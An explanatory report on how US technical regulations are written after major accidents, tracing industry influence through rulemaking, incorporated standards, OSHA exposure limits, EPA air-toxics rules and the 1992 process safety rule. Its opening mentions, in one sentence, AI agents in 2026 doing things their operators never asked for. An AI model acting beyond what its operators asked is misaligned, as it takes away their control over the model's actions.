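# Who Writes the Technical Rules After a Major AI Incident

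## From an accident to a technical rule

Technical rules are detailed, legally binding requirements on how firms build, test, run and report on things that can do harm, such as the pressure a valve must hold, the capital a bank must keep, or the days a manufacturer has to report a defect. Many follow a conspicuous failure. A drilling rig explodes, a bank collapses or, as in 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) do things their operators never asked for, and a government promises new rules. Politicians rarely write the detail themselves. The AI Now Institute, a research group on AI policy, observes that legislation tends to set out broad mandates and principles and leave the technical part to government agencies. The agencies draw on accident investigators, academics, private standards committees and the regulated industry, meaning the firms the rule will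 bind, their trade associations, and the consultants and lawyers they pay.

### The part of a rule that binds

The operative text of a rule specifies what a firm must do through definitions, thresholds, test methods, intervals, deadlines and exemptions. Suppose a rule for AI agents requires operators to "keep adequate logs". A firm that stores a week of partial records can argue that a week is adequate, and a regulator who disagrees has to win the argument, perhaps in court. If the rule instead requires operators to "keep complete logs for 180 days", an investigator who arrives five months after an incident can expect to find the records, and a firm that deleted them has plainly broken the rule. A politician could announce both versions in the same words, but somebody has to choose 180 days rather than 30 or 700, and decide whether "complete" covers only the commands the agent issued or also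 its intermediate reasoning. Those two choices determine most of the rule's cost and benefit.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes how the definition of "AI incident" affects what people monitor, report and investigate. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, covers situations in which an AI system caused or nearly caused real-world harm, while recent regulation tends to use narrower categories tied to harm. A near miss recorded in the database may therefore create no legal duty.

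Rules also differ in how much they leave open. A specification rule prescribes the means, such as a particular alloy, a particular test, or keeping logs for 180 days. A performance rule sets a result or a process and lets the firm choose the means. A performance version of the logging rule might require firms to be able to reconstruct any action an agent took in the past 180 days. Circular A-119, the White House Office of Management and Budget's policy on technical standards (OMB 2016), directs agencies to prefer performance rules where feasible and appropriate.

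*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), a defence of private standards for AI, describes the drawbacks of each kind of rule. Specifications give firms certainty, but they bind everyone to the regulator's choice, even a poor one, and can keep a technology from changing. Performance rules need a measurable outcome. Air pollution has one, but Mueller and Yoo doubt that AI does, because its risks have too many dimensions to reduce to a simple metric. They add that open-ended rules burden small firms most, because those firms cannot afford specialists to work out what compliance means. The choice of rule also affects who writes the technical detail. A specification rule puts it in the rulebook, where anyone can read it and ask where it came from, while a performance rule leaves much of it in the firm's own files.

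### The sequence, and who can insert wording

In the United States, an investigation normally follows a major accident, and a precisely worded recommendation can pass almost directly into law. The offshore drilling rules of 2010 show both this sequence and how much an emergency can change it. On 20 April that year, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded off Louisiana and killed 11 workers. The offshore regulator, then the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, based an emergency drilling rule on practices recommended in a Safety Measures Report, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2010), the government's daily journal of rules. President Obama had also appointed a national commission, but it published its recommendations, *Deep Water* (2011), in January 2011, three months after the rule took effect and too late to contribute to its text.

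A statute or an executive order may come between the investigation and the rule, which gives legislators, their staff and anyone who gives them drafts a chance to insert wording. Congress sometimes orders an agency to act and sets the schedule. More often, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), an agency uses powers it already has and chooses its own priorities, and an accident is one reason it may start a rule. Vague statutes have become riskier for agencies since a 2024 Supreme Court decision. The AI Now Institute explains that judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute merely because the statute is ambiguous.

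The agency then drafts a proposed rule, and outsiders have considerable influence on it before it is published. Staff gather information through what the Office of the Federal Register calls "informal conversations" with interested people and organizations. The agency may also publish an advance notice asking for ideas, or run a negotiated rulemaking, in which it invites interested groups to agree on terms and may adopt the result as its proposal. Small firms have a separate channel. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Basic Guide to Rulemaking and SBs* (2024), the Environmental Protection Agency, the workplace safety agency OSHA and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau must convene a review panel before publishing a proposed rule that would have a major effect on small business.

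"Significant" drafts then go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a branch of OMB. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), OIRA checks a draft's costs and benefits and whether it fits the president's policies, and it collects the views of other agencies and White House offices. Any of them can ask for changes to the wording.

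After publishing the proposal, the agency begins notice and comment, in which it takes written comments and answers them in the final rule. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs this process, doesn't set a length for the comment period. Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) notes that a standing executive order recommends at least 60 days. Anyone may comment, but the agency may not treat the comments as votes. It must base its decision on the data, expert opinion and arguments in the record, and the firms that run the equipment often hold the data.

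After a second OIRA review, the agency publishes the final rule with a preamble. The agency must explain there or in supporting documents what it changed since the proposal, and it must respond to all significant comments, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Inside the Federal Rulemaking Process* (2021). It can make minor changes, or changes that are a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. Major changes may require a supplemental proposal and another round of comments, so whoever shaped the first draft starts with an advantage.

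Many final rules refer to technical documents that a private committee wrote, often years earlier. Once a rule is in force, agencies also write manuals and guidance for firms and for their own inspectors, and they can do this without notice and comment. A manual that lists which records count as "adequate logs" may settle more than the rule did, and the agency can be persuaded in private to adopt a firm's reading.

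An agency can also skip the proposal if it finds "good cause", such as an emergency. It then issues an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has finished commenting on it. The 2010 drilling rule, for example, took effect on 14 October, and its comment period ran until 13 December.

### Five routes for industry text

The simplest way to make a technical rule after an accident is to adopt an existing document. On 15 October 2010 the offshore regulator published a second rule, which required operators to run a safety and environmental management system, a structured programme for controlling hazards. According to its abstract in the Federal Register (2010), the rule would make Recommended Practice 75 mandatory "in its entirety". The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, had written that document before the rig exploded. The agency had also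 proposed the rule before the explosion, in 2009, and closed the comment period that September, as the preamble to *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010) recounts.

Alternatively, a trade association writes a draft for the occasion and gives it to the agency. It can do so through a formal petition for rulemaking (which corporations and interest groups may both file), during negotiated rulemaking, or in the informal talks that precede a proposal. Such a draft can be harder to trace than a published manual because it may exist only in the agency's correspondence.

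Comments and meetings are the most visible route. Circular A-119, the policy that tells agencies to prefer private standards, itself went through it. OMB received over 80 comments on its proposed revision from companies, trade associations, standards bodies, academics and public interest groups. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates private standard-setting in the United States, later reported in Design World that the revised Circular had taken many of ANSI's points into account.

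Incorporation by reference gives an outside document legal force by citing it in a rule instead of reprinting it. The government used this method to make safety management systems mandatory, citing Recommended Practice 75, which API wrote. The national commission had concluded that API had for years fought regulatory approaches such as mandatory safety management systems, and that its role as the industry's chief lobbyist compromised its ability to serve as a "reliable standard-setter", according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*. In API's defence, its *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (2011) counted more than 235 API exploration and production standards, of which government regulations referred to eighty, about a third.

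A citation of this kind applies only to a particular edition. If the private body revises its document, the law does not change until the agency issues another rule. Agencies do this regularly. For example, a June 2026 rule, *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), brings in newer standards for measuring production and for safety. Readers may also have to pay for the text, because the standards body usually holds the copyright. OMB asks agencies to consider whether the body will offer free read-only access during the comment period, but an agency may use the standard even if the body will not.

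The last route leaves the detail out of the rule. The agency requires each firm to write a plan or build a model, then accepts it as compliance. The 2010 offshore rule, for example, required operators to develop their own management programmes within the framework of Recommended Practice 75. Inspectors then check each firm largely against the plan or model it produced.

### Why agencies accept it

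U.S. law partly determines who writes the technical rules. Section 12(d) of the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards, which are technical documents agreed on by members of private standards bodies. These standards bind no one until a law or contract makes them binding. An agency may use something else if the consensus standard is "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical", but the head of the agency must then send OMB an explanation. An agency that adopts the consensus standard doesn't have to explain its choice under the Act. The standards institute NIST has compiled the exceptions every year since 1997, most recently in its *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2025).

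This constraint is weaker than it sounds. Under OMB's Circular A-119, a standard is impractical if it would fail to serve the agency's regulatory needs or would be less useful than another standard, and the agency makes that judgement. An agency that wants to write its own threshold can therefore do so by completing some paperwork. The Circular also says a consensus body should be open to interested parties and balanced so that no single interest dominates, with due process, appeals, and general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity. Yet it acknowledges that fees and modes of participation can keep out small firms and public interest groups, and it lets agencies use private standards from bodies that do not meet this description. The label "consensus" is therefore poor evidence of who took part in writing a standard.

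Agencies also lack people and data. Mueller and Yoo argue that private actors collectively know more about AI than regulators do, and they cite the government's record of writing technology standards alone. In the 1990s it tried to standardize the Clipper Chip, a device that would have let police read encrypted communications. Few adopted it, a researcher found serious security flaws, and the government dropped it within a few years. But Mueller and Yoo also concede that the people with the deepest expertise often have interests that diverge from the public's. An agency that relies on these experts may adopt their interests as well.

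### What an accident does to the calendar

Deadlines are the remaining reason, and accidents make them tighter. Political scientists use the term potential "focusing event" for a sudden, relatively rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about almost simultaneously. The phrase comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach the government agenda, and the narrower definition comes from Thomas Birkland. In Kingdon's account, problems, politics and ready-made policies run as separate streams, and an opportunity for change opens when they meet. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which reviews this research and tests it on COVID-19, describes that opportunity as short, lasting about as long as the public and the media pay attention to the disaster and the recovery.

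Ordinary rulemaking does not fit into such a period. A significant rule goes through two OIRA reviews, each generally finished within 90 days. With 60 days for comments and the 60-day delay before the rule takes effect, the total can reach ten months, not counting the time needed to draft the text and read the comments. The emergency drilling rule took effect 177 days after the explosion. An agency on that schedule has little time to run tests or commission research, so an existing document has a large advantage over a better one that would have to be written. Existing proposals seem to have the same advantage in legislation. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and a deadlock implies that there were already proposals to consider.

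Focusing events change policy less reliably than this may suggest. DeLeo and colleagues report that many disasters never set off the mobilization that changes an agenda, and that some research finds single events tend to matter less than an accumulation of them. School shootings capture attention but seldom change policy. A new law does not prove that anyone learned anything either, since many only put more money into existing programmes. Birkland himself wrote in a 2018 workshop paper that the idea that events hasten policies aimed at the "real" problem is appealing but needs careful consideration. An accident gives both safety campaigners and trade associations better arguments for what they already wanted.

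Such rules therefore raise two questions: how often the regulated industry supplies the operative text, and how that affects the protection the public gets. Answering one does not settle the other. An industry manual may contain the best available number for a pressure limit because the industry ran the tests, while a rule that borrows no industry text can be weak because a trade association talked the agency out of a threshold. This is one reason why capture (the turning of regulation towards the industry's interest by the industry's own efforts) is harder to establish than authorship. Authorship still has to be established first, because judging the effect of industry wording requires knowing which words are the industry's.

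## Finding out who wrote a rule, and how often it was industry

A text trace is a search, provision by provision, for the earliest document that contains a rule's wording or numbers. Anyone with patience can do one for a US rule, because the agency publishes the proposal, the final text and the preamble, and keeps a public file, called a docket, of comments, studies and correspondence. Most of the work is clerical, but deciding what a match means is difficult. Researchers who wanted totals across many rules have used quicker methods, such as counting citations, comments or meetings, each of which measures something slightly different from authorship.

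### Tracing the text

1. List the operative provisions. Give each definition, threshold, test method, interval, deadline and exemption its own line. "Keep complete logs for 180 days" makes two lines, since the meaning of "complete" and the figure of 180 may come from different places.
2. Find the earliest document with the same wording or number. Start with the documents that the rule and its preamble cite. Then go through the docket, the statute, the accident report, earlier rules on the subject (including those of states and other countries), and the manuals, petitions and model rules of trade associations. Search for unusual phrases, and write down the edition and date of every match.
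3. Compare the versions. Set the proposal, the comments and the final text side by side, and mark where each line changed and who had asked for the change. For significant rules, add the drafts from before and after the White House review. Then follow the rule past publication, through amendments, lawsuits and guidance.
4. Label each line by its source: industry, agency, statute, union or public group, or other government. Text from a mixed private committee stays unlabelled until a membership list shows who controlled the vote.
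5. Record whether each change since the proposal made the rule stricter or looser. A longer deadline, a new exemption or a deleted test makes it looser. Include the requests that the agency refused.
6. Ask a second person to repeat the labelling without seeing the first set of answers, and publish how often the two agreed.

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) applied a scheme much like the fifth step to 90 air-pollution rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Law students read each rule's preamble and sorted EPA's responses to significant comments into five groups: agreed to weaken the rule, agreed to strengthen it, declined to weaken it, declined to strengthen it, and can't tell. Counting refusals matters because an agency that grants five of five industry requests has behaved differently from one that grants five of fifty. The study also shows why the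 sixth step is necessary. The coders' agreement fell well below 0.75 on some measures, and it was only 0.36 on changes that favoured public interest groups, partly because there were so few such changes.

In May 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) published a workplace air limit of 500 parts per million (ppm) for vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. Like most limits in the same table, it came from a list kept by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association despite its name. *Vinyl Chloride*, a case study, reproduces a 1959 letter written when 500 ppm was already the accepted limit. In the letter, a Dow Chemical toxicologist told his counterpart at B.F. Goodrich that long exposure at that level would cause "rather appreciable injury", and asked him to keep the opinion confidential. By then, industry experiments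 had found liver damage in rabbits at 200 ppm. Someone who traced the limit only to OSHA's table would label its source "agency", and someone who stopped at the ACGIH list would label it a professional association. Neither label records who held the evidence, so a careful researcher notes that in a separate column.

### Where a trace goes wrong

A rule may match an older industry document because both were copied from a third text, so a match does not prove that the agency copied from industry. Some of OSHA's 1971 standards, for example, were existing federal rules for government contractors. A company whose 1970 safety manual matches OSHA's text word for word may have copied the contractor rules. Dates alone therefore cannot settle who copied whom. Shared oddities help more, such as a misprint, a strange order of items, or a threshold of 17 where anyone starting afresh would have written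 15 or 20.

Shared engineering practice can make a rule match an industry document without any copying. Engineers who work with the same steel and equations tend to arrive at the same wall thickness, and almost everyone who needs a reporting period thinks of 30 days. If a competent drafter who had never seen the industry document would probably have written the same thing, the match is weak evidence of copying, and "shared practice" is a more accurate label than "industry".

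Government staff may also have helped to write the private text. According to agency reports collected by NIST, Consumer Product Safety Commission staff worked on voluntary standards for 88 products, product areas or hazards in the year to September 2024. When the Commission later adopts one of those standards, some of the wording may have come from its own staff.

All of these errors exaggerate industry's share, while undocumented contacts lead to underestimates. The law does not require EPA to record its conversations before it publishes a proposal. Wagner and colleagues quote a corporate official who spent about nine months on a 300-page document containing a draft regulation, a preamble and technical data, and gave it to the agency before the rulemaking had really begun. He thought it had "a tremendous impact". If nobody had put such a document in the docket, a researcher would trace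 its contents to the agency. The label "agency" therefore often means only that no earlier source has been found. Meeting logs, like those US bank regulators published for the Volcker rule on banks' own trading, fill part of the gap, but they usually list the names and the subject without the text that changed hands.

Tracing also requires an existing rule whose provisions can be labeled, so it misses lobbying that kept a rule from being proposed. *Ex Parte* (2014), a study of lobbying before the proposal stage, calls this agenda blocking and distinguishes it from agenda building, in which groups shape what an agency proposes.

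Later editions can omit evidence of industry's role. After critics objected to corporate influence on the ACGIH list, the association published a new edition of the documentation behind it in 1991–1993. Castleman (1994), in *ACGIH*, reported that the new edition no longer cited the unpublished company communications on which more than 100 of the limits had depended. Anyone tracing those limits today has to find the older edition. It can also be unclear which edition OSHA used. Histories of the 1971 limits usually name the 1968 ACGIH list as their source, but OSHRC, the tribunal that hears employers' appeals against OSHA citations, gives the 1970 list in its *Senco Products, Inc* decision, and OSHA's table marks some entries as 1970 additions. A researcher who used the wrong list would find changes that OSHA never made. Cited standards generally carry a fee, according to the Federal Register's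 *Code of Federal Regulations Incorporation by Reference*, so a long trace can also be expensive.

### What the standards databases count

The largest count covers standards that federal rules incorporate by reference. In August 2026, NIST's *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database* held 20,071 records of such citations in the Code of Federal Regulations (the collected text of federal rules), covering 8,463 different standards. The count shows that private technical text is a routine part of federal law, but not how much of it industry wrote. NIST's catalogue entry describes a historical collection that mixes voluntary consensus standards, industry standards, international standards and the government's own. A record may stand for one test method or an entire electrical code, and it doesn't identify who sat on the committee or why the agency wanted the standard. The database also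 omits some large classes of rule, including airworthiness directives and approvals of state air-quality plans.

NIST's yearly reports count the cases in which an agency used its own standard although a voluntary consensus standard existed. For fiscal year 2024, 23 agencies reported two new cases and a running total of 83. (NIST's web page for the same report gives six new cases and 81 earlier ones.) Comparing these 83 exceptions with the 8,463 standards doesn't show that agencies defer to private bodies 99% of the time. The total excludes the Defense Department and NASA, which report by category. Agencies need not report a standard of their own where no similar private one exists, and a threshold that an agency writes directly into a rule may never be reported. The reporting is also inconsistent. For example, the Consumer Product Safety Commission's entry gives its total as zero and then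 lists three standards.

Those three entries are more informative than the totals because each agency has to give its reasons. The Commission wrote its own bunk-bed rules because it wanted stronger protection against children getting trapped than the private standard gave. It rejected a private standard on lead in candle wicks as technically unsound.

The new entry for 2024 concerns button batteries, coin-shaped cells that can kill a child who swallows one. Congress ordered a rule in Reese's Law, named after a toddler who died that way. For products containing the batteries, the Commission adopted UL 4200A, a private standard from the testing organization UL. For the labels on battery packages, it assessed 14 existing standards, found that none met the statute on its own, and wrote its own text, drawing on several of them. A database of citations would include UL 4200A but miss the package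 labels. A text trace would classify the product requirements as committee text and divide the label requirements between the statute, the agency and the documents the staff borrowed from.

### OSHA's adoption of private standards in 1971

The government once adopted private rules by the hundred. Section 6(a) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, reprinted in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, required the Secretary of Labor to issue national consensus standards and existing federal standards as binding rules within two years, without notice and comment. He could leave one out only if it would not improve safety, and where standards conflicted he had to choose the more protective one. The opening section of the resulting rule, which appears in J. J. Keller's *Purpose and scope*, justifies this on the grounds that industries already knew these standards and the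 people affected had already had a chance to express their views on them.

OSHA's *National Consensus Standards and Established Federal Standards* came out on 29 May 1971, a month after the Act took effect and well within the Secretary's two-year limit. It covered ladders, fire exits, cranes, welding, sawmills and much else. The consensus standards came from two private bodies, the American National Standards Institute and the National Fire Protection Association. OSHA adopted only their mandatory provisions. Most subparts contain a section headed "Sources of standards", so the Labor Department did part of the work of tracing where the rules came from.

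The 1971 rules are an unusually clear example of private text becoming law in bulk, but private text does not always come from industry. Some of the 1971 text was already federal law, and the two standards bodies' committees included members from outside the firms that the rules would bind. Classifying each standard by who wrote it would require the committee lists from the 1950s and 1960s.

Researchers have done more of this work for the exposure limits. Robinson, Paxman and Rappaport (1991) report in *Implications of OSHA's Reliance on TLVs in Developing the Air Contaminants Standard* that OSHA adopted about 400 limits, most of them from ACGIH's list of threshold limit values (TLVs). In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, Castleman and Ziem (1988) traced the history of individual values and found that unpublished corporate communications had been important for 104 substances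 and were the only documentation for 15 of them. Their attempts to get copies of the material mostly failed. Robinson and colleagues later wrote that all 104 values were based only on unpublished allegations, but that is true only of the 15. They also report that Dow representatives serving as consultants to the ACGIH committee influenced the values for three substances in which the company had an interest.

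The federal limits then changed little while ACGIH kept updating its list. By 1987 ACGIH had lowered 234 values below OSHA's limits and added 168 substances that OSHA did not regulate. OSHA had issued only 13 new rules, covering 26 substances. It decided to update its whole list at once, again from the ACGIH list, saying that no other list was readily available.

Robinson and colleagues tested that claim against the recommendations of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research agency that advises OSHA. NIOSH had published numerical limits for 160 substances, but only 14 of the 428 limits in OSHA's 1989 rule matched a NIOSH limit. NIOSH testified that the limits for 98 substances were not protective enough. It had its own limits for 50 of them, and OSHA's limit was higher every time, by a median factor of 2.5 and in a few cases by a factor of 1,000.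 OSHA also left out 42 substances because ACGIH had no limits for them.

Robinson and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. NIOSH considered only health, while OSHA also has to consider whether firms can afford and achieve a limit, and NIOSH itself thought some of its figures were out of date. Even so, the study compares limits from different sources for the same substance, which few other studies of authorship can do, and the source made a large difference.

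A federal appeals court struck down the 1989 limits in 1992, and the 1971 limits came back into force. According to ISHN's *OSHA* (2015), a trade magazine report, 95% of the limits had not changed since 1971. The head of OSHA at the time called them "dangerously out of date".

### Counting comments

Most research on who influences rules uses public comments. Marissa Golden's 1998 study, one of the first, examined a small set of rules from three agencies. Business filed most of the comments at two of them, yet Golden found no undue business influence on the results. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) covered more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters, unlike others, had an important influence on the final rules, and that this influence grew with business's share of the comments. Wagner and colleagues report that over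 57% of the comments came from business, 22% from nongovernmental organizations and 6% from public interest groups.

Yackee's *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006) examined 40 rules and 1,444 comments and found that attention from Congress limited the influence of interest groups, while attention from the president did not. This is directly relevant to rules made after accidents, which Congress tends to watch closely.

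Lobbying continues at the White House, where docket comments count for less. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 rules that OMB reviewed. Rules that attracted lobbying were more likely to change during the review. Change was also more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

Newer work uses software to compare the texts of comments and rules. Maraam Dwidar, a political scientist, did this for a large number of rulemakings. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, summarizes her results as showing that agencies do change rules in response to interest groups, especially when the comments come from coalitions of diverse organizations. This qualifies the picture of business dominance. Such software might also speed up a text trace, but it can't replace one, since a comment often shares phrases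 with a final rule only because the commenter was quoting the proposal. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) write that research has yet to account for the role of insider expertise in agency rulemaking.

Studies that begin with landmark policies find a smaller role for business. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that the groups policy historians credit with significant policy changes are often advocacy groups that claim to represent the public, although business groups and trade associations are far more numerous. Both findings can be true, because an advocacy group may win the decision to regulate while firms decide what the test method measures, and policy histories seldom cover test methods.

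### Before the proposal and after the final rule

Wagner and colleagues followed rules through every stage, which the comment studies did not do. The 90 rules they studied, issued between 1994 and 2009, make up nearly all of EPA's limits on toxic air pollution from large industrial sources. Each covers one industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to base its numerical limits on what the lowest-emitting plants achieve, so the agency needs data that only the plants have.

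EPA had an average of 178 recorded contacts with outside groups before each proposal. About half were correspondence that followed EPA's own requests for information. The rest were informal, and most of those were with industry.

| | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal, average per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comments on the proposal, average per rule | 35 | 2.4 |
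| Share of rules on which the group commented | 100% | 48% |
| Petitions and lawsuits after the final rule, filed alone | 9 | 4 |

State regulators had about nine informal contacts per rule before the proposal. Industry then filed an average of 81% of the comments, a larger share than in Yackee and Yackee's sample. The difference may reflect how technical these rules are.

Commenters raised 22 significant issues per rule on average, and EPA made changes in response to 13 of them. Of those changes, 83% weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. The number of weakening changes rose with the number of industry comments (correlation 0.56). EPA turned down about a third of requests to weaken a rule and more than half of requests to strengthen one.

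The 83% figure needs careful interpretation. EPA's preambles generally don't name industry commenters, so the study assumed that weakening changes came from industry and strengthening ones from public interest groups. The coders could not reliably tell large changes from small ones. Agencies may also find it safer to delete requirements than to add them, because a new requirement can surprise people who had no chance to comment on it. Wagner and colleagues also consider that EPA may have expected pressure and proposed a stricter rule than it wanted, in which case some of the weakening was planned. The figure covers only changes, so it leaves out any provision that industry supplied before the proposal and nobody challenged.

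EPA revised 70% of the rules at least once after publication, about five times each, mostly without notice and comment. Roughly a fifth of the rules drew petitions or lawsuits. In a separate study of hazardous waste rules, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese found such challenges to 44% of them. About half of those cases settled, and most of the settlements involved only regulated industry. A rule on wood preserving drew comments from 267 individuals and groups, but only three groups went to court over it. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund did not, and the litigation undercut positions they had won earlier. Tracing the text only as far as the final rule would have credited them with wording that did not last.

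Public interest groups did have a large effect on timing. Courts ordered EPA to issue 73% of the rules by a deadline, after lawsuits that Wagner and colleagues attribute mainly to these groups. The researchers suggest the deadlines may have backfired, because an agency in a hurry depends more on the firms that have the data. A government that sets a short deadline after an accident runs the same risk.

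### Why nobody has a rate for rules after an incident

None of these datasets shows how often industry writes the operative text of a rule that an incident prompted. NIST's records do not give the reason for a rule. The comment studies sampled rules by agency and period. EPA issued its air-toxics rules on a statutory timetable, and major newspapers covered only 12 of the 90.

The existing percentages may also not hold for rules written after incidents. Publicity probably brings in more participants from outside industry. In the air-toxics study, public interest groups filed an average of 9.7 comments on each rule that newspapers covered and 1.4 on each of the others. Most of the coverage came after the comment period, though, so the groups may have attracted the press rather than the reverse. If Yackee's result holds, attention from Congress limits the influence of interest groups. Haste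 favours industry because it gives an advantage to whoever already has a document ready. Nobody has measured the net effect of these pressures.

Calculating how often industry wrote the rules would also require an agreed list of rules to count, and "prompted by an incident" is hard to define. The offshore safety management rule of October 2010 followed the Deepwater Horizon explosion, but the regulator had proposed it the year before. The list would have to include incidents after which an agency did nothing, because otherwise the figures would leave out cases where industry blocked a rule.

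Three case histories, one each from chemicals, finance and medical devices, cannot show how often industry writes the rules. Even if industry text dominated only 37% of rules, three rules drawn at random would all be dominated by it about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). Three such cases would therefore be consistent with any rate from about 37% to 100%. Well-known cases are also not random draws. Historians, litigants and congressional committees investigate the rules they suspect industry helped write, so those rules have the best records. OSHA's 1992 process safety rule is traceable largely because so many people kept the drafts. Case histories can show how industry text gets into a rule and what happens afterwards. To estimate the rate to within ten percentage points either way, researchers would need to trace a random sample of about 96 rules, drawn from a list of incidents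 they had fixed before checking who wrote the rules.

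## Chemicals: the process safety rule after Bhopal and Pasadena

Since 1992, the US process safety management rule (29 CFR 1910.119) has governed plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. A covered plant must write down what it knows about each process, analyse how the process could fail, train operators, inspect equipment, review changes before making them, and investigate incidents. It is mostly a performance rule, since the plant chooses how to do each of these things. Its wording is easier to trace than that of most rules. In the preamble to *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), OSHA went through the text paragraph by paragraph, named the firms, unions and trade associations that had asked for changes, and often quoted the wording they wanted.

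### From Bhopal to the final rule

In December 1984 a leak of methyl isocyanate from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people by the count OSHA used. Later estimates are far higher. OSHA investigated American producers and users of the chemical and found that its standards covered routine exposure but did little about large releases. In August 1985 a release at a plant in Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people. After a programme of special inspections, OSHA concluded that inspectors had to examine a plant's management systems as well as its physical condition.

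Organization Resources Counselors (ORC), an industry consulting group, turned that conclusion into a recommended standard in December 1988. ORC quoted OSHA's report on the inspections back to the agency, including its finding that specification standards "tend to freeze technology" and its call for performance-oriented standards on the overall management of chemical production. The basic idea of the rule therefore came from OSHA's inspectors rather than from industry, though ORC worked it out in detail.

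In October 1989 an explosion at the Phillips 66 chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 24 people and injured 132, by OSHA's figures. Three months later API published Recommended Practice 750, *Management of Process Hazards* (RP 750), and on 17 July 1990 OSHA proposed its rule. *Process Hazard Management Documents, Practices Compared* (Ozog and Stickles, 1991) traced both documents to the ORC report. Ozog and Stickles worked at Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm that helped refineries adopt RP 750. They counted eleven areas in RP 750 and twelve elements in OSHA's proposal, and found only one element that RP 750 did not specifically address: informing and training contractors. That issue had come up at Pasadena because a contractor had been working near the release.

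Because the OSHA rule and RP 750 share this source, a paragraph of the rule that resembles RP 750 may have come from ORC instead of API. Either way the text came from industry, but it is wrong to say that API wrote the rule. OSHA did not treat RP 750 as a voluntary consensus standard, and it wrote in the preamble that no consensus standard on the subject existed.

Four months after OSHA's proposal, the Clean Air Act Amendments of 15 November 1990 required the agency to issue a process safety standard within a year and listed 14 things it had to contain. Most of these, such as written procedures, contractor training, pre-startup reviews and incident investigations, matched paragraphs that OSHA had already proposed. Congress added a duty to consult employees and give them access to records, and required hazard assessments to identify earlier releases that could have been catastrophic.

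The list made a structure recommended by an industry consulting group the legal minimum, which also helped OSHA defend the rule against White House objections. In September 1990, OMB had objected that OSHA had not considered cheaper alternatives. It suggested letting each firm use its hazard analysis to decide which of the other requirements it needed, and having the rule expire after five years if accidents did not fall significantly. OSHA replied that Congress had left it no such flexibility on the elements, and that a five-year expiry could end the rule before it had fully taken effect.

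OSHA held hearings in Washington and in Houston, where the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union had asked for a hearing. It received more than 175 comments and almost 4,000 pages of hearing testimony, and issued the final rule in February 1992, more than seven years after Bhopal.

### Eight provisions, traced

The table compares the proposal with the final rule and gives the source and direction of each change.

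| Provision | Proposal, 1990 | Final rule, 1992 | Source of the change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost technical information | Plants may rebuild it from a hazard analysis for any process started before 1980 | Plants may rebuild it only where the original no longer exists, whatever the date | Industry: wording from RP 750 | Mixed |
| Leak detection | Hazard analysis must cover the plant's controls | Same, with detection methods named as an example | Industry: API | Slightly stricter |
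| Methods of hazard analysis | Six named methods | The six, or another appropriate method | Industry: dozens of firms and associations | Looser |
| First round of hazard analyses | No period given | Within five years, at least a quarter a year from the second | Industry: firms that asked for five years; OSHA refused API's seven | Looser |
| Refresher training | Every year | At least every three years | Industry: API, Chevron, DuPont; same interval as RP 750 | Looser |
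| Telling OSHA that a plant is covered | Raised as a question only | Not required | Industry objections; OSHA pointed to reports already sent to EPA | Stricter option refused |
| Employee participation | One employee who knows the process on the analysis team | Also consultation on every element, access to documents, a written plan | Statute, read broadly at the Steelworkers' urging | Stricter |
| Repair of equipment outside safe limits | Before further use | Before further use, or "in a safe and timely manner" with interim safeguards | Industry: phrase proposed by Amoco | Looser |

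The rule's refresher training requirement can be traced to specific comments. API asked for training every three years, the interval already in RP 750. DuPont suggested that employers set the frequency "in consultation with employees," with no more than three years between sessions. The final rule includes both the consultation and the three-year limit. The Steelworkers and the International Chemical Workers instead wanted at least 80 hours of initial training for managers and supervisors in charge of the most dangerous operations, 40 hours for workers who could affect those operations, and 40 hours of refresher training a year for both groups. OSHA refused to set any number of hours, saying that plants and workers differ too much.

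Unions wanted a representative on the teams that analyse hazards and investigate incidents, but many companies opposed this. OSHA did not require union representation on the teams, though it did require companies to consult employees.

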